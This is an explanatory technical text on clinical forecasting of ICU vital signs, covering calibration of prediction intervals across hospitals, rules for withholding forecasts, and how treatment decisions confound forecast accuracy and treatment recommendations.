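These results don't transfer directly to intensive care. The heart rate data came from only six recordings of volunteers doing a breathing meditation, without drugs or ventilators, and the recordings were too short for the long-range test. Adler and colleagues also didn't check beyond the 10th and 90th percentiles, but a clinician would look at the lower end of a 95% interval, the 2.5th percentile, to judge whether a patient might be in serious trouble within the hour.

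## Calibration in new hospitals and rules for withholding a forecast

Prediction intervals with 95% coverage at one hospital can have much lower coverage at another. The cause is distribution shift, a difference in patients, equipment or care between the data used to build the model and the setting where it is now used. A hospital can recalibrate the model on its own patients, widen the intervals as errors are observed, or withhold the least trustworthy forecasts.

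### What changes between hospitals

Conformal prediction sets an interval's width from past errors, so it works only if errors at the new hospital resemble those at the old one. Blood pressure swings more in patients with septic shock than in people recovering from planned surgery. If this makes the forecast errors 50% larger, and they follow a bell curve, 95% intervals calibrated on the surgical patients will contain only about 80% of the true values.

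Sensors also differ in how often they measure. An arterial line measures blood pressure continuously, but a cuff measures it only when it inflates, and the monitor repeats that reading until the next inflation. *Disentangling Monitor Hardware Artifacts and Smoothing Lag* (Jia, 2026) found that repeats made up 98.85% of the readings in cuff data from 455 operations in Seoul. The data were stored every two seconds, but the cuff inflated only about every two and a half minutes. A model that treats repeats as new readings will seem to forecast the next reading almost perfectly, and its prediction intervals will be too narrow for the patient's real pressure.

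Charting habits have a similar effect. A model trained on monitor readings taken every five minutes may receive hourly nurse entries at a new hospital. If the software fills the gaps with the last available value, as TFT-multi does, the "current" blood pressure may be nearly an hour old.

Hospitals also choose different measurements. If doctors test lactate (a blood marker of poor circulation) only when they are worried, a missing result usually means that the patient is fairly well, but it may not mean this in hospitals where the laboratory is slow or testing habits differ.

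### Calibrating by missing measurements

One possible remedy is to calibrate separately for patients with and without a particular measurement. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on predictions of death in hospital, using information from the first day in intensive care. The data covered 106,488 patients from 82 eICU hospitals and 58,879 from six care units at the Boston hospital that supplied the MIMIC-IV data. Each patient received a prediction set, which could contain "dies", "survives", both or neither, and was meant to contain the true outcome 90% of the time.

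In eICU, about 60% of the hospitals provided training data for each model. Another 10% were used to choose the measurement whose share of missing values varied most between hospitals, which was urine output in half of the runs and the highest bicarbonate level in the other half. A further 10% provided the calibration errors, which were used to set one threshold for patients who had the measurement and another for those who lacked it. The remaining 20% were for testing.

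The table shows the gap between actual coverage and 90%, in percentage points, for whichever of the two patient groups was further off. XGBoost is a model made of many small decision trees.

| Data and model | Gap with one threshold | Gap with separate thresholds | Gain, test patients pooled | Gain within hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eICU, logistic regression | 4.0 | 2.1 | 1.91 | 0.45 |
| eICU, XGBoost | 2.9 | 2.6 | 0.34 | −0.23 |
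| eICU, neural network | 2.9 | 1.7 | 1.17 | 0.04 |
| MIMIC-IV, logistic regression | 8.3 | 5.2 | 3.13 | Same (one unit per test) |
| MIMIC-IV, XGBoost | 6.0 | 4.1 | 1.83 | Same |
| MIMIC-IV, neural network | 5.8 | 2.9 | 2.87 | Same |

With the test patients pooled, separate thresholds narrowed the gap in all six settings, by a median of 1.9 points. The 95% confidence interval included zero only for XGBoost in eICU.

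A hospital, however, needs to know how large the gap is among its own patients. You et al. also calculated the gap at each of 76 eICU hospitals and averaged the results. By this measure, the gain from separate thresholds was less than half a point for logistic regression and close to zero for the neural network. For XGBoost, the gap grew slightly. None of the three differences was clearly distinguishable from zero after correction for multiple comparisons, so the increase for XGBoost may be due to chance.

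Grouping patients by predicted risk worked better in five of the six settings, and in all six when You and colleagues looked for the worst gap across dozens of other measurements. For XGBoost in eICU, that worst gap was 2.0 points with risk groups and 11.6 with missingness groups. A practical drawback is that patients move between risk groups whenever the developer updates the model that defines them.

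### How opposite errors cancel

An example adapted from You et al. shows how pooling can hide errors. Two hospitals with the same number of patients forecast MAP with a coverage target of 90%. Half of the patients at each hospital have a lactate result. Errors are spread evenly between zero and the maximum in the table.

| Patients | Interval | Hospital A | Hospital B | Pooled coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
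| With a lactate result | Forecast ±16 mmHg | Errors up to 20 mmHg, 80% coverage | Errors up to 14 mmHg, 100% coverage | 90% |
| Without a lactate result | Forecast ±17.6 mmHg | Errors up to 10 mmHg, 100% coverage | Errors up to 22 mmHg, 80% coverage | 90% |

Coverage pooled across the hospitals is exactly right for both groups of patients, but coverage at each hospital is 10 percentage points off for each group. At hospital A, intervals for patients with a lactate result miss twice as often as they should. The pooled figures also depend on the hospitals' sizes. If hospital A had 80% of the patients, pooled coverage would be 84% for those with a result and 96% for those without, even if coverage within each hospital stayed the same.

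Cancellation explains most of the lost gain for logistic regression and the neural network, but weighting caused the loss for XGBoost. Pooled coverage for patients without a urine output record mostly reflects the hospitals where such patients are common. A hospital that measures urine output in almost everyone contributes few such patients, so poor coverage there barely affects the pooled figure.

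The study predicted deaths, but the same arithmetic applies to blood pressure intervals. A maker who tests a forecaster at ten hospitals should publish the coverage and number of patients for each hospital.

### How far coverage can fall

The worst failure comes from a study of diagnosis. Eniolade (2026), in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, trained five models to identify chronic kidney disease from the records of 400 patients in Vellore, India. The models' prediction sets were meant to include the correct diagnosis for 90% of patients. They did so for 80% to 98% of held-back patients from the same data set, but for only 21% to 25% of 97 patients from Boston.

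Logistic regression made the same prediction for all 97 people and was correct for 23 of them. Exactly 23 had kidney disease, so the model had probably classified everyone as having it.

This was an extreme test. Kidney disease affected 62.5% of the Indian patients and 23.7% of the Boston patients. Seven of the 24 inputs, including appetite and several urine findings, were missing from the Boston data, so Eniolade filled them in with typical values from India. The Boston records were a small demonstration set meant for software practice. A forecast of MAP is also less likely to lose so much coverage, because it starts from the patient's current pressure. The study shows that a conformal guarantee can fail almost completely in a new population, but it does not show how much coverage a vital sign forecaster would lose.

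*Development and Validation of an Interpretable Conformal Predictor* predicted deaths from sepsis with the same 90% coverage target and found a milder result. The error rate was 10.5% in MIMIC-IV and 11.8% across the many hospitals of eICU. Coverage fell only slightly, but the share of patients whose prediction set contained both outcomes, whom the system refers to a clinician, rose from 29.4% to 38.6%. The 11.8% is an average over hospitals, so the error rate could be too high at some and too low at others.

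Jia's blood pressure forecasts are closer to ICU monitoring, although they come from surgery and look only 30 seconds ahead. Each forecast has a lower bound that the next MAP should fall below only 5% of the time. Jia calibrated the bounds on the steady middle phase of 315 operations and tested them on other patients at the same hospital. Over whole operations, MAP fell below the bound 5.1% of the time. In patients aged 65 or older monitored only with a cuff, it did so 6.8% of the time during the steady phase and 9.9% while they were going under anesthesia or waking up, nearly twice the intended rate even though the hospital was the same.

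### Recalibrating on local patients

The simplest way to adapt the forecasts to a new hospital is to leave the model unchanged and repeat the calibration on that hospital's patients. The software runs without showing its forecasts until it has recorded enough forecast errors on those patients to set a new interval width.

When forecasts have larger errors for patients without a lactate result, a separate threshold gives those patients wider intervals. But a threshold set at the old hospital will still be too low if the errors for these patients are larger at the new one. Only data from the new hospital can reveal that difference, and local calibration uses those data to correct the threshold.

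The number of patients limits how finely a hospital can calibrate. If a hospital calibrates to a target coverage of 95% using one forecast from each of 100 local patients, coverage for future patients has a standard deviation of about two percentage points. With 400 patients, the standard deviation is about one point. A hospital that wants separate interval widths for patients with arterial lines and patients with cuffs needs that many patients in each group for the same precision.

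A hospital with too few outcomes of its own to calibrate forecasts can reweight errors from the original hospital. If patients whose blood pressure is measured by cuff are three times as common there as at the original hospital, each of their errors counts three times as much. This corrects for the different mix of patients, but it assumes that forecasts for cuff patients have similar errors at both hospitals.

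Jia combined reweighting with separate calibration by age group and sensor type. For older patients monitored with a cuff while going under or waking up from anesthesia, misses fell from 9.9% to 3.0%. But the bound moved from an average of 14.5 mmHg below the forecast to 24.1 mmHg. For a forecast of 80 mmHg, this lowers the bound from about 66 to about 56, which is too low to rule out hypotension.

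### Adjusting the width as readings arrive

Adaptive conformal inference continues to recalibrate while the system is running. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced it in 2021. Each time a true value arrives, the method adjusts the failure rate that determines the width of the next interval. Gibbs and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, give the formula as

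αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

The target failure rate α stays fixed, for example at 0.05, while αₜ is the rate in use at step *t*. errₜ is 1 if the true value fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside. The step size γ determines how much each result changes αₜ. The software then uses the (1 − αₜ₊₁) percentile of its recent errors as the next margin, so a smaller αₜ₊₁ means a wider interval.

With γ = 0.01, a hit raises the rate by 0.0005 and a miss lowers it by 0.0095. One miss therefore offsets 19 hits, which is the right ratio for a 95% interval. According to *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025), long-run coverage approaches the target even if the data keep changing.

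This method suits vital signs because the software can check a one-hour forecast after an hour, whereas it may have to wait weeks to check a prediction of death in hospital.

The intervals can still adapt too slowly to a sudden change. Suppose a patient starts bleeding at noon, and the model issues a one-hour forecast every five minutes. The first miss registers at 12:05. By then, the software has already issued forecasts for every point up to 13:00. The miss lowers αₜ from 0.05 to 0.0405, which changes the next interval from 95% to 96%. If every later reading also misses, αₜ falls below zero at 12:30, after six misses, and the formula gives an infinitely wide interval.

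A larger step reacts faster but makes the width less stable. A 95% interval should miss about once in every 20 forecasts by chance. With γ = 0.05, one such miss would turn it into a 99.75% interval, and a second miss in a row would make it infinite.

Errors can also cancel over time, as they do between hospitals. Gibbs and Candès discuss the criticism that their original method may reach the right average by swinging between intervals that are too wide and too narrow. Their newer version runs several step sizes in parallel and favours those that have recently done best. They found no such swings in tests on stock market volatility and COVID-19 case counts, but neither behaves much like blood pressure.

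Jia tried a related method on the surgical forecasts. In older patients monitored with a cuff, it reduced misses from 6.8% to 5.1% in the steady phase. While they were going under anesthesia or waking up, misses fell from 9.9% but were still 7.6%. Those forecasts were for 30 seconds ahead, so feedback came quickly. An ICU system that has to wait an hour for each result would adapt more slowly.

### When to withhold a forecast

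Abstention means withholding a forecast when the model or its input data are unreliable. For example, recalibration can't correct a forecast based on a disconnected sensor, so the system should withhold it. The manufacturer needs to write the rules for abstention before testing.

The software should withhold its forecast while a nurse flushes the arterial line or draws blood through it, and when the signal goes flat or stops. For cuffs, Jia counts a reading as new only if the systolic, diastolic or mean pressure has changed by more than 0.5 mmHg, and treats a gap of more than 10 seconds as lost data.

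A sensor check must not discard readings from real emergencies, since a recorded MAP of 30 mmHg could come from a faulty line or a dying patient. Jia's work on brain monitors shows how to test for this. About every ten minutes, these monitors send a test current through their electrodes, which can make brain activity look flat when it isn't. Jia's filter removed 97.9% of these false flat periods and kept 99.2% of the periods of genuine deep suppression. The maker of a blood pressure forecaster should report what share of false readings its own checks remove and what share of genuine ones they keep.

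Forecasting systems also need a rule for missing inputs, such as withholding the forecast if the latest arterial reading is more than five minutes old. Filling in a missing value can work less well than using a model built without that input. Jia took a model developed on patients receiving anaesthetic through a drip and applied it to patients receiving anaesthetic gas, replacing the missing pump data with zeros. Among older patients whose blood pressure was measured by cuff, mean arterial pressure fell below the forecast's lower bound 9.1% of the time, compared with 7.4% for a version built without pump data. A simpler backup model may therefore be a reasonable alternative to withholding the forecast.

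The software can also check whether a patient resembles those in its training data, for example by using the rebuilding error that Wang and colleagues use to set interval widths. This error is sensitive to sensor drift, a changed mix of patients and irregular sampling. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, a sepsis model with such a check. COMPOSER compares each case with stored examples of patients with and without sepsis, and labels the case "indeterminate" if it is not similar enough to either group.

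The last kind of rule withholds a forecast when its interval is too wide to show whether to treat or wait. *Extending ROC Analysis to Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction with an Interval-Based AUC (iAUC)* (2026) proposes abstaining whenever the interval contains the decision threshold. For a threshold of 65 mmHg, an interval of 52 to 62 supports preparing treatment and one of 68 to 80 supports waiting. An interval of 50 to 74 contains the threshold, so the forecast would be withheld.

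Whether to withhold that last forecast depends on its use. Software that recommends treatment should make no recommendation. On a display, the wide interval may be more useful than a blank space, because hypotension may still be more likely than not, as in the earlier example, where the forecast was 62 mmHg with this same interval.

Even if 95% of all intervals contain the true value, the share may be higher or lower among the intervals that staff see once some forecasts are withheld. *Selective Prediction Intervals* (2026) used X-rays, face photographs and other standard data sets to test a model that learns when to withhold a prediction. It warns that the model's accepted predictions have no coverage guarantee for a finite sample. A hospital can restore a guarantee of average coverage by finalizing its rules for withholding forecasts before calibrating only on forecasts that pass them,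 provided that the calibration patients resemble future ones.

### Which patients lose their forecasts

Researchers usually use selective risk to measure the accuracy of a system that can withhold forecasts. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) defines it as the total error among accepted predictions divided by the number accepted. If a system accepts and issues 800 of 1,000 possible forecasts and 40 of those are wrong, its selective risk is 5%. A system can often lower this figure by withholding more of the difficult cases, so readers also need to know the share withheld to interpret it.

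The overall share is not enough either, because abstention may be most common in the sickest patients. The iAUC paper applied its rule to predictions of in-hospital death for 16,342 MIMIC-IV stays. The models flagged a patient if the predicted risk was above 20% and abstained if the 90% interval for that risk contained 20%. The flagged shares below are percentages of all survivors or all deaths, calculated from the paper's results.

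| Model | Withheld, survivors | Withheld, deaths | Survivors flagged, without and with abstention | Deaths flagged, without and with abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 4.9% | 12.0% | 7.8%, 5.5% | 34%, 29% |
| Random forest | 11.5% | 29.1% | 8.2%, 3.9% | 44%, 29% |
| Gradient boosting | 18.6% | 45.3% | 9.3%, 2.6% | 50%, 25% |
| Neural network | 28.3% | 62.1% | 10.2%, 1.1% | 49%, 17% |

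With abstention, the neural network raised hardly any false alarms, but it flagged only 17% of the patients who died, down from 49% without abstention. It gave no prediction for 62% of the patients who died, probably because their predicted risks were more often near the 20% threshold, while most survivors had risks far below it.

COMPOSER had the opposite pattern in its ICU data, withholding 25% to 28% of predictions for windows without sepsis and 12% to 14% for windows with sepsis. Typically, only about 1% of septic patients had predictions withheld for all their sepsis windows. Shashikumar and colleagues attribute this to their choice of stored examples, which let them control the rejection rates for septic and non-septic cases separately. A maker can prevent abstention from falling mainly on the sickest patients, but has to design and test for that.

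Abstention can also discard good forecasts and keep bad ones. In *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, Lechuga López (2026) tested models that identify medical conditions from ICU data. Withholding the uncertain predictions could make performance substantially worse, because the models often assigned high uncertainty to correct predictions and low uncertainty to incorrect ones, especially for rarer conditions. Common summary measures could hide this problem.

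The maker of a blood pressure forecaster should report the share of forecasts withheld before hypotension and at other times, with the reason for each. Sensitivity calculations should count a forecast withheld before an event as a miss. If 100 events occur and the software withholds forecasts before 20 of them and alerts before 72 of the other 80, sensitivity is 90% among the forecasts issued but 72% across all events. The longest period that any patient went without a forecast is also worth reporting.

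Better coverage for the sickest patients can leave more cases undecided. In the eICU data of You and colleagues, XGBoost's prediction sets with separate missingness thresholds had 89.5% coverage overall but included death for only 16.1% of the patients who died. Calibrating by predicted risk and outcome together raised the share for patients who died to 90.8%, but the sets for 63.7% of all patients then contained both death and survival.

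## How treatment distorts forecasts

Every test described so far compares a forecast with what the monitor later recorded, and those recordings depended on treatment. Staff raised the vasopressor dose when blood pressure fell and turned up the oxygen when saturation dropped. A model trained on such records predicts how patients will do under usual treatment. Its forecasts can be accurate and well calibrated and still mislead a doctor who wants to know what a different dose would do.

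### The question a forecast answers

Hinrichs and colleagues gave their forecasting models vital signs but no medication data. However, ICU staff treat patients to reach targets, which for most are a mean arterial pressure of at least 65 mmHg and an oxygen saturation of at least 92%. A network trained on almost 20,000 admissions can learn the effects of this treatment from the vital signs. Hinrichs and colleagues think their networks may have learned to account for what staff do. Such a model can forecast that a falling blood pressure will recover because staff usually treated such falls in the patients it was trained on.

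Let *h* be everything in a patient's record so far and *a* a treatment that staff might give over the next hour. An ordinary forecast of the average MAP is then

forecast = Σ *P*(*a* | *h*) × *E*(MAP | *h*, *a*).

*P*(*a* | *h*) is the share of past patients with record *h* who received treatment *a*, and *E*(MAP | *h*, *a*) is those patients' average MAP afterwards. The sum includes every treatment that staff chose, so the forecast averages over usual care.

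A doctor choosing a dose needs to know what the average MAP would be if every patient with record *h* received treatment *a*. This can differ from *E*(MAP | *h*, *a*), the average among patients with that record who did receive *a*, when staff had reasons for choosing *a* that the record does not contain. Statisticians call this confounding, because the effect of the treatment is mixed up with the reasons for giving it.

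### A stable forecast and a halved dose

Suppose a patient with septic shock is receiving norepinephrine and has had a MAP of about 74 for three hours. The model forecasts 74 in an hour, with a 95% interval of 66 to 82. The doctor concludes that the patient has stabilised and halves the dose, and half an hour later the patient's MAP is 58.

The model had learned from 100 past patients with the same readings and the same dose. Staff left the dose unchanged in 90 of them, and MAP averaged 74 an hour later. Staff halved the dose in the other 10 because they had warm skin and looked better, but nobody recorded these signs. MAP in this group also averaged 74. The model therefore forecast 74, the average across all 100 patients, which was right for patients with this record under usual care. If the doctor had left the dose unchanged, MAP would probably have stayed near 74.

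The new patient had cold, mottled skin and still depended on the drug. The earlier tests would not have exposed the danger, because no past patient who resembled this one had their dose halved. Adding the planned dose to the model's inputs would not have helped either, because the average blood pressure recorded after halving was also 74 mmHg. The hospital's log will show a 16 mmHg error, even though the forecast was correct for the treatment that similar patients had received.

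A forecast can also prove wrong when it leads staff to withhold treatment. Suppose a patient's mean arterial pressure is 67 mmHg and falling. If staff in the past nearly always increased the vasopressor at that point, the model may forecast a recovery to 72 mmHg. A nurse who sees this forecast and decides to wait is withholding the treatment that the predicted recovery depended on.

### Harm that looks like accuracy

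When a hospital bases treatment on forecasts, the treatment changes the data that the hospital uses to check those forecasts. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) proved that a model can harm patients by changing their treatment while its accuracy stays the same or improves. They call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC does not fall once the hospital starts using it, and harmful if some group of patients does worse than under the old treatment policy.

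The proof uses two groups of patients, one treatment and a yes-or-no outcome. Before staff use the model, they treat either everyone or no one. Afterwards, they treat only patients whose predicted chance of the outcome is above a threshold, so treatment changes for just one of the groups.

Suppose a hospital's intensive care unit has been giving ECMO to all patients with severe lung failure, and then limits it to those with a predicted survival above 50%. Group A has 100 patients, of whom 60 would survive with ECMO. Group B has 100 patients who have had a stem-cell transplant, of whom 30 would survive with ECMO and 10 without it. The model correctly predicts survival with ECMO as 60% for group A and 30% for group B, so group B loses the treatment.

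| | Before the model | After the model |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors in group A | 60 | 60 |
| Survivors in group B | 30 | 10 |
| Share of survivors given the higher prediction (sensitivity) | 60 of 90, 67% | 60 of 70, 86% |
| Share of deaths given the lower prediction (specificity) | 70 of 110, 64% | 90 of 130, 69% |
| AUC | 0.65 | 0.77 |

When a model can make only two possible predictions, its AUC is the average of its sensitivity and specificity, as an appendix to the 2023 preprint shows. By this measure, the model looks considerably better even though twenty more patients have died.

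If the groups are the same size and their survival rates are *a* and *b*, sensitivity is *a* / (*a* + *b*) and specificity is (1 − *b*) / (2 − *a* − *b*). Both rise when *b* falls. Taking an effective treatment away from the group with the worse outlook lowers *b*, which widens the gap in survival between the groups. The full proof covers groups of different sizes and every direction of change.

A rise in AUC can also accompany a benefit. Which it is depends on the old policy and on who now gets the treatment:

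| Before the model | AUC afterwards | Staff treat patients with a good predicted outcome | Staff treat patients at high risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone treated | Rises | Harm | Benefit |
| Everyone treated | Falls | Benefit | Harm |
| No one treated | Rises | Benefit | Harm |
| No one treated | Falls | Harm | Benefit |

Early treatment for predicted hypotension belongs in the last column, in the rows where no one was treated before. If the treatment works, the AUC falls because the events the model predicted no longer happen (a later section covers how to monitor such a model). A rise would be a bad sign. For example, a model might predict death, and staff might respond by aiming for a higher blood pressure in the older patients at greatest risk. In the OPTPRESS trial, more patients died with the higher target. If that happened here, deaths would become more concentrated among the flagged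 patients and the AUC would rise.

A calibration check would reveal the problem with the ECMO policy, since the model predicted 30% survival in group B and only 10% survived. Retraining on the new data, the obvious fix, would make the problem worse. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe a similar transplant patient whose predicted survival is 9%, just under a cut-off of 10%. Doctors withhold ECMO, such patients die, and the retrained model predicts 0% survival. If ECMO improves, the hospital never finds out, because it no longer offers ECMO to these patients.

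Van Amsterdam and colleagues also proved that, in their setting, a model that is perfectly calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for deciding on treatment. Such a model's prediction for each group equals the group's outcome rate under the old treatment, before deployment, and under the new treatment, afterwards. The two rates must then be equal, so either the treatment did not change or the change had no effect. A hospital therefore can't take steady calibration as evidence that acting on the forecasts helps.

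These proofs assume that staff previously treated either everyone or no one and that patients come in two types, which isn't true of vasopressors in intensive care. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave those extensions to later work. In their simulations with moderate treatment effects, some harmful policies raised the AUC by more than 0.1 even when the treatment was beneficial on average. Their table is for checking afterwards whether a model introduced without a proper trial may have done harm, and they don't recommend using it to evaluate a new model.

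*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* uses "operative" for self-fulfilling prophecies that don't change the outcome. For example, if doctors withdraw treatment from a patient who would have died anyway, the prediction changes only how the death comes about. The record would look the same if the patient could have lived, so nobody can tell the two cases apart. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. That could slow the cycle of predictions confirming themselves, but almost every outcome in an ICU follows a treatment decision, and discounting them all would leave little to learn from.

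### Models that take the planned treatment as an input

The natural next step is to give the model the upcoming treatment as an input. He and Chiang did this with TFT-multi and found that the forecasts were almost as accurate with the wrong vasopressor schedule as with the right one. In *DRIFT*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tried to make a model's forecasts depend more on the schedule. DRIFT makes its main forecast with a temporal fusion transformer, the design behind TFT-multi. A second network then uses the vasopressor schedule to step forward an hour at a time and can make small corrections to that forecast.

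DRIFT forecasts 27 measurements up to 48 hours ahead. In 6,046 MIMIC-IV admissions, its average error for mean arterial pressure at eight hours was 8.88 mmHg, compared with 9.00 for a plain transformer with the same schedule and 11.02 for repeating the last value. The new design reduced the plain transformer's error by only 0.12 mmHg.

Liu and colleagues also audited the models by replacing each patient's future vasopressor schedule with another patient's and comparing the new forecast with what had happened. A false schedule should make a model less accurate if the model uses it. Where the swap changed at least one hour of treatment, DRIFT's MAP error grew by 0.21 to 0.26 mmHg more than the plain transformer's. As it should, almost all of the change in DRIFT's forecasts came after the hour in which the two schedules first differed.

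DRIFT responds to the treatment schedule, but the audit can't show that it responds correctly, because the recorded pressure followed the real treatment and nobody knows what it would have been under the borrowed one. One of the less accurate models in the study reacted even more strongly to the swap. Liu and colleagues say that DRIFT does not estimate outcomes under other treatments or recommend treatments, and that their results don't establish a causal effect or a clinical benefit.

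DRIFT's treatment input is also crude because it records only whether the patient received any of five vasopressors in each hour. Halving the norepinephrine in the earlier example would leave that input at "yes", so the forecast would not change.

*Learning Response-Aware Patient Dynamics for Respiratory Support* (Lu and Nemati, 2026) describes treatment in more detail. Its model receives the type of breathing support (room air, ordinary oxygen, high-flow oxygen or a mask ventilator) and settings such as oxygen flow and mask pressure. It uses six hours of history to forecast the next six hours. Each predicted change has two parts, one that depends on the patient's condition and one associated with the support, which is set to zero for room air.

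Lu and Nemati trained the model on 6,762 patients and tested it on later patients from the same institution and on 791 from another. At the second institution, its overall error was 0.880 standard deviations, the same as for a simpler network with the same inputs and slightly below the 0.901 for repeating the last value. When they counted only measurements that had changed noticeably, the model's advantage over repeating the last value was 4.2% at the second institution and about 10% at the first.

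All of these tests used the support that patients actually received. Lu and Nemati never varied it to see how the forecast would change, and they make no claim about what another kind of support would have done. They warn against reading the second part of the predicted change as the effect of the treatment. Patients usually breathe room air because they are well enough to do so, so part of what the model associates with a mask ventilator may be due to severe illness. Lu and Nemati also rule out using the predictions to choose respiratory support.

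In *TWICE*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) went furthest in testing whether a model has learned what drugs do. Their model, also called TWICE, is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots. It was trained on the records of 127,332 ICU patients from one Massachusetts health system and continues a patient's record one event at a time. To predict an event such as hypotension, they sampled 50 possible futures per patient and counted how many contained it. Across 19 prediction tasks, the model's average AUC was 0.836, compared with 0.834 for the best of 144 conventional set-ups trained on those tasks. For hypotension, its AUC was 0.020 higher than that set-up's.

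Researchers tested "what if" questions by writing a drug order into the record, letting the model continue, and comparing the result with forecasts in which the drug was forbidden. They had decided in advance what the answers should be, including side effects, the effects doctors want, and the effects of a drug that should make the patient worse.

| Situation and order | Event | Expected change in probability | TWICE's change (percentage points) |
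|---|---|---|---|
| High potassium, insulin | Glucose below 70 mg/dL within 6 hours | Rise | +3.1 |
| Start of ventilation, dexmedetomidine (a sedative) | Heart rate below 50 within 6 hours | Rise | +3.3 |
| Start of ventilation, propofol (a sedative) | MAP below 65 mmHg within 2 hours | Rise | +2.2 |
| High potassium, insulin | Next potassium below 5.5 mmol/L, within 4 hours | Rise | +1.8 |
| High potassium, potassium chloride | Next potassium below 5.5 mmol/L, within 4 hours | Fall | +1.3 |
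| Low blood pressure, norepinephrine | Next MAP at least 65 mmHg, within 1 hour | Rise | −1.4 |

TWICE correctly found that pantoprazole, a stomach drug that should not affect these measurements, barely changed them. But giving patients potassium seemed to lower their potassium, and norepinephrine seemed to make recovery from low blood pressure less likely.

The pattern makes sense if the model has learned to associate drug orders with sicker patients. Doctors start norepinephrine when blood pressure is low and not recovering by itself, so the patients who get it in the records tend to be doing badly. Doctors rarely order a drug for its side effects, so the associations between drugs and their side effects are less distorted. The problem doesn't seem unique to TWICE. A standard statistical method fitted to the same situations made norepinephrine look far worse, as if it lowered the chance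 of recovery by 14.7 percentage points.

Lyu and colleagues also compared TWICE with two real trials. Its predictions matched one trial, which had found no effect on deaths, but its predicted deaths hardly changed with any drug, so the match is little evidence that its predictions are accurate. In the other trial, dexamethasone had cut the death rate of ventilated COVID-19 patients by about a third. TWICE predicted a reduction of 5%, with a range that included no effect. Lyu and colleagues conclude that it is "not yet a twin", meaning a virtual copy of the patient on which doctors could test treatments.

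TWICE predicted hypotension better than its best conventional rival, but it estimated the effect of the main drug for hypotension in the wrong direction. This is strong evidence against judging a treatment model by how accurate its forecasts are.

### What a recommendation needs beyond a forecast

Recommending a treatment means comparing a patient's possible outcomes under two or more options, when only one of those outcomes will be observed. Models built for this purpose estimate the outcome under a stated treatment, which Balcarcel and colleagues call prediction under intervention. They accept that a model used only to estimate risk may not need causal methods. A model needs them once its output influences treatment, directly or indirectly, especially when hours pass between the prediction and the outcome. The TRIPOD+AI reporting checklist does not require authors to discuss how treatment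 prompted by a model could change the model's performance.

When the data come from ordinary care, developers have to assume that the record contains every factor that influenced both the treatment choice and the outcome. For a vasopressor, these factors include the look of the patient's skin, suspected bleeding, the pressure target and any decision to limit treatment. The developers should list them and say which ones the model receives as inputs. Data from a randomised trial avoid this problem because treatment was assigned at random.

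Similar patients must also have received each of the treatments being compared. Statisticians call this overlap, or positivity. The halved-dose example had no overlap for patients who did not look better, because staff had never halved their dose. Overlap can be nearly as scarce in real data. *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care* found that clinicians treating sepsis avoided vasopressors about 85% of the time. Lyu and colleagues used a method that relies on overlap to estimate insulin's effect on high potassium, and found only 113 stays in which both choices were plausible. The 95% interval for the effect ran from −47 to +2 percentage points, which is too wide to help choose a treatment. The software should make no recommendation where overlap is missing.

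No one can prove that the record is complete, so the next step is to work out how much a missing reason could matter. Suppose norepinephrine truly raises MAP by 6 mmHg, but cold skin, which the record omits, goes with a MAP 12 mmHg lower an hour later. If 70% of treated patients have cold skin and 10% of untreated patients do, the records will show a difference of

6 − 12 × (0.70 − 0.10) = −1.2 mmHg.

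A hidden factor that is more common in one treatment group can make a drug appear to raise or lower blood pressure. A sensitivity analysis calculates how strong that factor would have to be to explain the apparent effect. Suppose a model favours a drug because mean arterial pressure was 3 mmHg higher with it. A hidden factor that raises pressure by 10 mmHg would explain the whole difference if it were 30 percentage points more common among patients who received the drug. Doctors can then judge whether such a factor is likely. A recommendation that such a modest factor could overturn isn't safe to follow.

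Even a good analysis of this kind rests on assumptions, so the last requirement is a prospective comparison in which only some patients or teams get the recommendations. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer to randomise caregivers, since a doctor who has seen the output for one patient can't easily forget it when treating the next. Balcarcel and colleagues object that such trials are slow and costly, and that care may have changed by the time they report. That is a fair argument for smaller and faster trials, but not for trusting a dose that nobody has compared with an alternative. US rules for fluid recommenders already require evidence linking the recommendation, what staff did and what followed. A later section covers the results of trials of acting on forecasts.

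### The AI Clinician and what followed

In 2018, researchers at Imperial College London tried to derive doses directly from patient records. Their AI Clinician used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from sequences of situations, actions and results which actions lead to the best final result. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* reports that the system used data from 17,083 patients with sepsis in the older MIMIC-III database. The system divided each stay into four-hour blocks, assigned every block to one of 750 patient states, and suggested a dose of intravenous fluid and of norepinephrine for each.

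In the validation data, fewer patients died when the doses they received matched the suggestions. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applied at the Point of Care* took this to mean that such dosing exceeds "by many-fold the lifetime experience of human clinicians" in improving outcomes. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) cites an estimate that sepsis treatment models could cut mortality from around 13% to around 5%, but calls the influence of treatment on individual patients "largely unknowable".

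Confounding could produce the same pattern even if the doses made no difference. Imagine 100 patients with mild sepsis, of whom 10% die, and 100 with severe sepsis, of whom 50% die, whatever dose they get. The two groups look the same in the recorded data, so the system suggests a low dose for all 200. Doctors can tell who is more ill, and they give the low dose to 90 of the mild patients and 20 of the severe ones. Among the 110 patients whose dose matched the suggestion, 19 die (17%). Among the other 90, 41 die (46%). The system's suggestions appear to save lives, but the death rates differ only because the doctors gave the low dose mostly to patients who were less ill.

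The four-hour blocks are another weakness. Norepinephrine acts within minutes, so one block can contain a fall in blood pressure, the start of the drug and the recovery, with no record of their order.

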